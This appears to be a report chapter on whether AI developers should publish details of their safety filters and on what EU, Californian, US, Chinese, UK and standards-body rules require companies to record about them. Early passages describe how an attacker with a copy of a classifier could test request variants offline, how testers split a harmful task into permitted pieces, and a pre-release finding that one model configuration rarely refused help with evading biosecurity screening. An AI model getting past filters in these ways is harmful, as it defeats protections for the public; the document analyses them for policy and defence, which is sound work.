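Developers withhold details mainly because attackers could use them. OpenAI calls the safeguards chapter in the Astra card a public summary of a longer internal report, which includes information "potentially useful to attackers". Anthropic briefly planned a hidden safeguard for Fable 5 and gave a further reason for hiding it, that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it.

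How much a published detail helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could learn without it. Anyone who gets a refusal knows that the request scored above the threshold. Learning that the threshold is 0.5 rather than 0.4 adds very little, unless the attacker can also see the scores.

A copy of the classifier would help an attacker far more than its error rate would. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the provider closes an account after five attempts. An attacker then has about a 5% chance of getting a request through. With a copy, the attacker could test 1,000 versions of the request without the provider seeing them, find about ten that pass and send only one. The provider would see a single request that its filter had classified as harmless, so closing accounts would no longer offer any protection. This is a good reason to keep the classifiers for the most dangerous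 subjects private, but not to withhold their error rates.

Whether to publish the rules that a filter applies is harder to decide. A precise public list of what a developer allows helps an attacker divide a harmful task into permitted pieces, as the testers from Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1. But security staff need the same list to know which work the filter will interrupt, and nobody can measure a false positive rate without knowing what counts as a mistake. Anthropic publishes its categories of hacking despite the risk of helping attackers.

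Critics of secrecy reply that outsiders can't check claims about protections they can't see, and recent errors support their argument. No reader of Anthropic's February risk report could have noticed that the biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms. OpenAI's wrong setting in the health test was a much smaller error, but it shows that configuration mistakes also get into published results. Secrecy also allows a company with a weak filter to give the same excuse for silence as a company with a strong one.

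The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This principle applies only partly to filters, because a cipher's owner can replace a leaked key in moments, whereas a developer whose classifier leaks has to train a new one. Still, a filter that depends on a secret design is fragile, because testers and attackers can work out a good deal of the design from its refusals.

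Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat would publish the design of the guardrails but restrict access to exact thresholds and the details of exploits. The public loses little from this, since a threshold of 0.5 means nothing to someone who can't run the classifier. Error rates should be public. If a company publishes a recall of 95%, attackers learn that about 1 in 20 undisguised harmful requests gets through. They could find that out by trying, but a hospital choosing between two products can't easily find it out any other way.

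Whether a developer publishes a filter's known gaps has to depend on whether the main danger is accident or deliberate misuse. If the pharmacy chain admits that its filter doesn't work in Spanish, Spanish-speaking customers know to call a pharmacist, and hardly anyone can use the information to do harm. If a developer admitted the same about a filter against biological weapons, it would be telling the people the filter is meant to stop how to get around it.

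### Redacted reports and private access

Developers can also give different readers different amounts of detail. OpenAI's safety advisers and leadership used the full internal report on Astra's safeguards to decide whether to release the model, while the public got a summary. OpenAI also built three detailed scenarios of biological attack to test its protections. It keeps these scenarios private, but selected outside experts have seen and commented on them.

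Anthropic publishes its August risk report with redactions. A redaction normally leaves a visible gap, so readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, and they can ask an evaluator with fuller access about it. This is an advantage over a summary, which can leave out an inconvenient result without any sign that it is missing.

Testers with private access can find problems that neither kind of document would reveal. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model in several configurations. One had the biological classifiers turned off but kept the trained refusals, another had neither, and others had the full production safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, about three weeks before the public release.

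SecureBio asked each configuration for help with evading biosecurity screening. The assistant always refused with the production safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with only the classifiers off. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused in that setting. After SecureBio reported the weakness, which the classifiers had masked, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task.

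A tester with access only to the finished product would have found nothing wrong, but the weakness would have mattered if the classifiers had ever stopped running, as Anthropic's did on its contractor platforms. OpenAI itself disclosed a related problem. The GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and the company then adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is often critical of OpenAI, praised the company in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* for reporting this plainly, but added that the changes had only partly solved the problem.

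Private access does not fully replace publication. The developer decides which evaluators to admit, which configurations to give them and how long they have. SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept it from checking the final safeguards. The public also has to wait for results. SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, so for the 15 days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, customers had only OpenAI's own account of how well the safeguards worked.

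## What do laws and official guidance require to be recorded?

Most laws and official guidance on AI cover filters only under broad terms such as "mitigations" or "cybersecurity measures". A few name filters directly, and China's rules recommend a minimum length for keyword lists. None of the laws or guidance documents in this table explicitly requires a company to keep a dated record of every filter setting.

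| Instrument | Who must comply | Does it name filters? | Who sees the record | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements for AI inventories | Nobody | Yes, as an example | Whoever the company chooses | Voluntary, published in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, with some duties for deployers | No | Authorities and assessment bodies | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
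| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | No | Authorities on request, and partly the businesses that build on the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | Yes, as an example | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Voluntary, in use |
| EU bans on sexual imagery | Providers and deployers | Yes, in the explanatory text | No set record | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
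| California's frontier AI act | Developers of the largest models | No | The public, with redactions, and a state office | Applies since January 2026 |
| US procurement memorandum M-26-04 | Federal agencies, and suppliers through contracts | Not in its minimum list of documents | The agency that buys the model | Agencies had to adopt it by March 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | Yes, with numbers | The regulator | Apply since August 2023, with a newer standard since November 2025 |
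| UK transparency standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | No | The public | Government policy, not a statute |
| NIST generative AI profile | Nobody | Yes | Whoever the company chooses | Voluntary, published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that seek certification | No | Auditors | Voluntary, published in 2023 |

### The G7 inventory

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the parts in a piece of software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, worked with the European Commission on guidance for extending these inventories to AI. The agencies published it on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. France's agency, ANSSI, expects to adapt the guidance as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial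 intelligence* (2026).

The guidance groups its entries into seven clusters: the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. In the security properties cluster, under "security controls", the working group gives "input/output filters" as an example of a control specific to AI. It also lists defences against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read.

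A safety classifier can also appear elsewhere, because it is itself a model. The system cluster should list all the AI models in a system, and the models cluster should give each one's name, version, producer, known limitations and hash. A hash is a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. The pharmacy chain can't compute a hash for its host's classifier because it has no access to the file, so under the guidance, it should enter "unknown".

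None of the clusters has a field for a filter's threshold, whether the filter is on, or what happens when it fires. When the chain lowered its output filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, mistaken blocks roughly tripled, but every component in the inventory stayed the same. The chain could add its error rates under performance indicators, although the examples there are measures such as robustness to manipulation and system uptime.

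These omissions make sense given the inventory's purpose. If researchers find a flaw in a classifier, a security team can search its inventories for every product that contains it, and it doesn't need thresholds to do so. The working group warns that an inventory is not enough on its own and needs to feed into other security tools.

The guidance creates no legal duties, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. Separate guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), covers ordinary software parts such as the chain's redaction program. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* advises organisations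 that buy software to request an SBOM, so the chain could cite this advice when asking its host for one.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The most extensive documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices.

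Those duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

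Once the duties apply, a provider must write technical documentation before it releases a system and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. Authorities can inspect it, and so can notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale. Hogan Lovells explains that the provider must keep the documentation for ten years. The public has no right to see it. Deployers receive only the instructions for use, so Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, advises them to ask the provider in writing for a summary of its risk management.

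The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain. It never mentions filters or guardrails, but several items are broad enough to cover them:

| Item in Annex IV | What a provider could record about a filter |
|---|---|
| System architecture, and how components feed into each other | Where the filter sits and what it reads |
| Test data, measures of accuracy, and signed and dated test reports | Error rates and the examples behind them |
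| Accuracy for specific groups of people | Mistakes by dialect or age |
| Cybersecurity measures | Filters against attacks |
| Risk management system | The harm each filter is there to prevent |
| Changes the provider planned in advance | The range of thresholds it may use |
| Relevant changes over the system's lifetime | New classifiers and new thresholds |

A provider that filled in all of these would have most of a guardrail record. However, the annex doesn't specifically require a record of what happens when a filter crashes, who can turn the filter off or which users skip it. A careful provider would cover these as sources of risk, but a provider could address every heading without mentioning them. The word "relevant" is also open to interpretation, since one company might log lowering a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 as a relevant change and another might regard it as routine tuning.

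Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has yet to design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus extended this relief to firms with fewer than 750 employees that also stay under a financial limit, such as €150 million in annual turnover. If the form has no space for filters, many of these firms will probably not describe them.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates has to comply with these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether replacing a filter counts as a significant design change. If it does, some providers will have a reason to keep an outdated filter.

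Some national agencies have published their own advice in the meantime. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide to the technical documentation. The guide's references include the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* has required developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, to keep technical documentation. They must give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million became possible a year later, according to the compliance guide RiskTemplate (2026).

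artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the required contents. There, "filtering" refers to cleaning the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk, a category that generally starts at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, must also describe their evaluations, any adversarial testing and, "where applicable", the architecture of the surrounding system. A filter belongs in the architecture description, but the developer could name it without giving its error rates.

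A separate list covers what the developer must tell businesses that build on its model. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and how it interacts with software outside the model. It doesn't include how often the developer's filters make mistakes. The pharmacy chain could therefore receive everything on the list and still not know whether the model has any filter for drug misuse.

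The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. That chapter lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation, and requires mitigations to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking.

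A company that has signed the chapter must send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must describe the safety mitigations and their limitations, and the company must update it if something seriously weakens its case that the model is safe. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office should therefore know much more about these companies' filters than their customers do.

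### Bans that depend on safeguards

The clearest mention of guardrails in EU law is in the Omnibus, in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

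The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, output controls, "runtime prompt guardrails", content classification and filtering, and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material, even when people try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

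The regulation does not require a particular record, but a provider can hardly show a reduction without measurements. OpenAI's counts of forbidden images before and after filtering for ChatGPT Images 2.0 are the kind of evidence that would help. The provider would also need records of complaints and fixes to show that it corrected reported misuse.

A safeguard's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. In January, Grok blocked such images on a social network but not in a separate app. A provider that did this now would have trouble arguing that its safeguards reliably prevented the images, even if the filter on the network never failed.

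Deployers have a narrower duty. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, so a shop that uses a poorly protected image generator for advertising does not break it. A business that builds an image tool on someone else's model and offers it under its own name is probably a provider, which would make it legally responsible for the quality of its filters.

### The pharmacy chain's duties

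If the chain's chatbot served customers in Ireland, the chain would have to comply even if its head office were outside the EU. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act also covers companies elsewhere whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

The chain rents its model, but it assembled the chatbot, wrote the system prompt and offers the result under its own name. That probably makes it the provider of the chatbot as well as its deployer. The duties then divide as follows:

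| Company | What it controls | Main duties under the AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, its training and any filters of its own | Document the model, inform businesses that build on it and, for a model with systemic risk, reduce that risk |
| Cloud host | The classifiers behind the input and output filters | None for supplying these classifiers, unless they become part of a high-risk system |
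| Pharmacy chain | The thresholds, system prompt and redaction program | Tell customers they are talking to an AI, mark its output and support staff training |

The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) says that companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also put a machine-readable mark on the output, which is a form of post-processing. Systems already on the market by August had until 2 December to comply. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission adopted its final guidelines on these duties on 20 July.

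None of these duties requires the chain to write down its thresholds. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and over-the-counter medicines is not on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so the technical documentation duties don't apply to it. The chain's fifteen-field record of its output filter is therefore voluntary under the Act.

Suppose the chain switches off the filter for treatment questions, and the chatbot starts telling customers like Anna whether they can combine ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The AI Act does not require the chain to log the change, repeat its tests or tell anyone. Other laws still apply, including those on pharmacies, product liability and personal data. If an answer harmed a customer and the chain had no record of the change, it would find it hard to show that it had acted carefully.

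The chatbot's legal category depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies in, for example, instructions and advertising. If the chain advertised the chatbot as a personal medicines adviser, it could become a medical device. If it did, and devices of its class need independent assessment, it would also be a high-risk AI system, and the chain would need the full technical documentation from August 2028. Switching off the filter alone would expose customers to much the same danger, but might not change the category. An authority could argue that the chatbot's behaviour shows its real purpose, but the chain could point to its written description.

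A filter can also meet the Act's definition of a "safety component", which since July has covered any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The treatment filter seems to meet this definition, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk. The relevant rule also requires the filter to belong to a product that is covered by listed EU safety laws and needs independent assessment.

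If the chain had instead bought a finished high-risk chatbot from a medical software company, it would be a deployer and would have to follow the instructions for use. Switching off a filter that the instructions require would breach that duty. The change could also count as a substantial modification if it affected the system's compliance and the seller had not planned for it. The chain would then become the provider and take over the provider's duties.

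The Omnibus sets out in more detail what the original provider must give the new one after such a takeover: sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a company whose product is not high-risk can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system. Sellers of general chatbots can easily add this to their terms, and many probably will.

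The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component, such as the host's classifier, must also have a written agreement setting out the information and technical access the provider will get. The agreement is a good place to require notice before the host replaces the classifier. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a provider that downloads an open safety filter may have to do all the testing itself. Companies can now be fined for neglecting either of these duties to cooperate.

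National authorities would supervise the chain, whereas the AI Office supervises assistants, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying model. The Office can order these developers to explain their systems and retain documents, so it could ask for unpublished filter settings. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August, but Data Protection Report (2026) points out that in practice enforcement can begin only where member states have set up those authorities.

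### California and US federal buyers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns only catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't cover errors like a wrong answer about ibuprofen.

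A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it mitigates such risks and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. The Act doesn't mention content filters, so the developer decides how much detail to give about them. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

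The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include actual catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model. Leaving a filter off doesn't appear to qualify if there are no known consequences.

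In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 to govern how federal agencies buy language models. It implements an executive order that requires such models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report unsuitable answers, and a model, system or data card, and agencies can ask for more.

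A filter could easily affect neutrality, for example by blocking questions about one political party more often than questions about another. But a supplier could meet the minimum requirements with a card that describes only the model. An agency that wants to know about filters should therefore ask for this information in the contract and specify what the supplier must do when it changes them.

### China's numerical tests

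China sets the most detailed requirements for filters. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an official filing.

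A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, explains how to carry out the assessment. A national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025. These are some of the 2024 document's figures:

| Item | Requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, covering 17 types of risk |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 500, with a refusal rate of at least 95% |
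| Questions the service should answer | At least 500, with a refusal rate of at most 5% |
| Sample for each refusal test | At least 300 questions |

Unlike most of the other instruments, the document limits mistaken refusals as well as misses, so a service can't pass by refusing everything that sounds political or medical. But the limits are fairly loose. A chatbot that wrongly refused 5% of 200,000 questions a month would refuse 10,000 of them. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because the test questions are deliberately close to sensitive subjects.

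The refusal tests are more informative than the minimum list length because they measure what the service does. A company can reach 10,000 entries by adding spelling variants, and a long list may block more harmless text without catching much more of what it should. But a 95% refusal rate on a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and it doesn't show whether the model or a keyword filter produced the refusals.

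The document also tells providers to check users' inputs with keywords or classifiers, and to take measures such as suspending service when a user enters illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. Attempts that the filter misses don't count towards those totals.

The regulator receives the assessment, but the public generally learns only that a service has completed its filing, so citizens can't check whether a keyword list covers more than the law requires. This secrecy is more harmful than it would be for a filter against biological weapons, because the prohibited content includes political speech.

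China also regulates one kind of post-processing. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. The rules are unusually clear about recording exemptions from this guardrail. A provider that supplies content without the visible label at a user's request must set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and keep a log of who received the content for at least six months.

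### The UK register, NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and other public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public, to publish records of tools that interact with people or significantly influence decisions about them. Each record names the tool's owner and describes the tool's purpose, its technical design, the human role in decisions, and the risks and mitigations.

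The standard has no heading for filters, though a department could describe a chatbot's filters under technical design or mitigations. The records are public, so if the pharmacy's chatbot belonged to a government health service, Anna might be able to look up who ran it and what risks its owner had identified. She would learn about the filter's failure to check doses only if the owner chose to mention it.

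The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile in 2024 as a voluntary companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile recommends content filters against harmful, false or illegal output and notes that they can use fixed rules or machine learning. It also recommends regular checks on whether people can get around safety measures and whether the measures still work. A company that follows this advice will have dated test results, but NIST does not set a minimum recall or check companies' records.

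ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. Its controls include technical documentation, event logs and a clear division of responsibility between a company and its suppliers. The last would help the pharmacy chain, whose output filter has two owners. The standard doesn't mention content filters or set an error rate, so a certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI but is weak evidence that any particular filter catches what it should.

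### Changes between reports

Filters can change more often than most official reports are updated. Anthropic, for example, gave Fable 5 two new classifiers within six weeks without changing the model's weights. California requires a new report for a new or substantially modified model. Each developer must explain how it decides what counts as substantial, and a developer could reasonably conclude that adding a classifier around unchanged weights doesn't qualify. The half-yearly update under the EU code could arrive after both classifiers had been added.

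An accidental gap in filtering, like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, is even less likely to appear in a report on mitigations, because the report describes the filters the developer believes are running. To catch such a gap, a regulator would have to ask for operating data, such as monthly counts of the exchanges each classifier checked.

The rules also leave out many of the companies that choose filter settings. California's act and the EU's model duties apply to developers, while the pharmacy chain and thousands of similar businesses set thresholds for products that are not high-risk. Requiring full technical documentation from all of them would be expensive, and most of their filters guard against fairly minor harms. A lighter rule could require them to keep a dated log of filter changes and show it to an authority after a serious complaint. Machine-readable files such as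 Policy Cards could produce much of that log automatically.

Lawmakers could require companies to record each change to their filter settings when they make it and to keep the entry for several years. Companies could keep this log private, because publishing every change would tell attackers when a classifier is temporarily off. Similar rules already exist in California, which requires developers to retain the information they redact, and in the EU, where the AI Office can order companies under its supervision to preserve documents.
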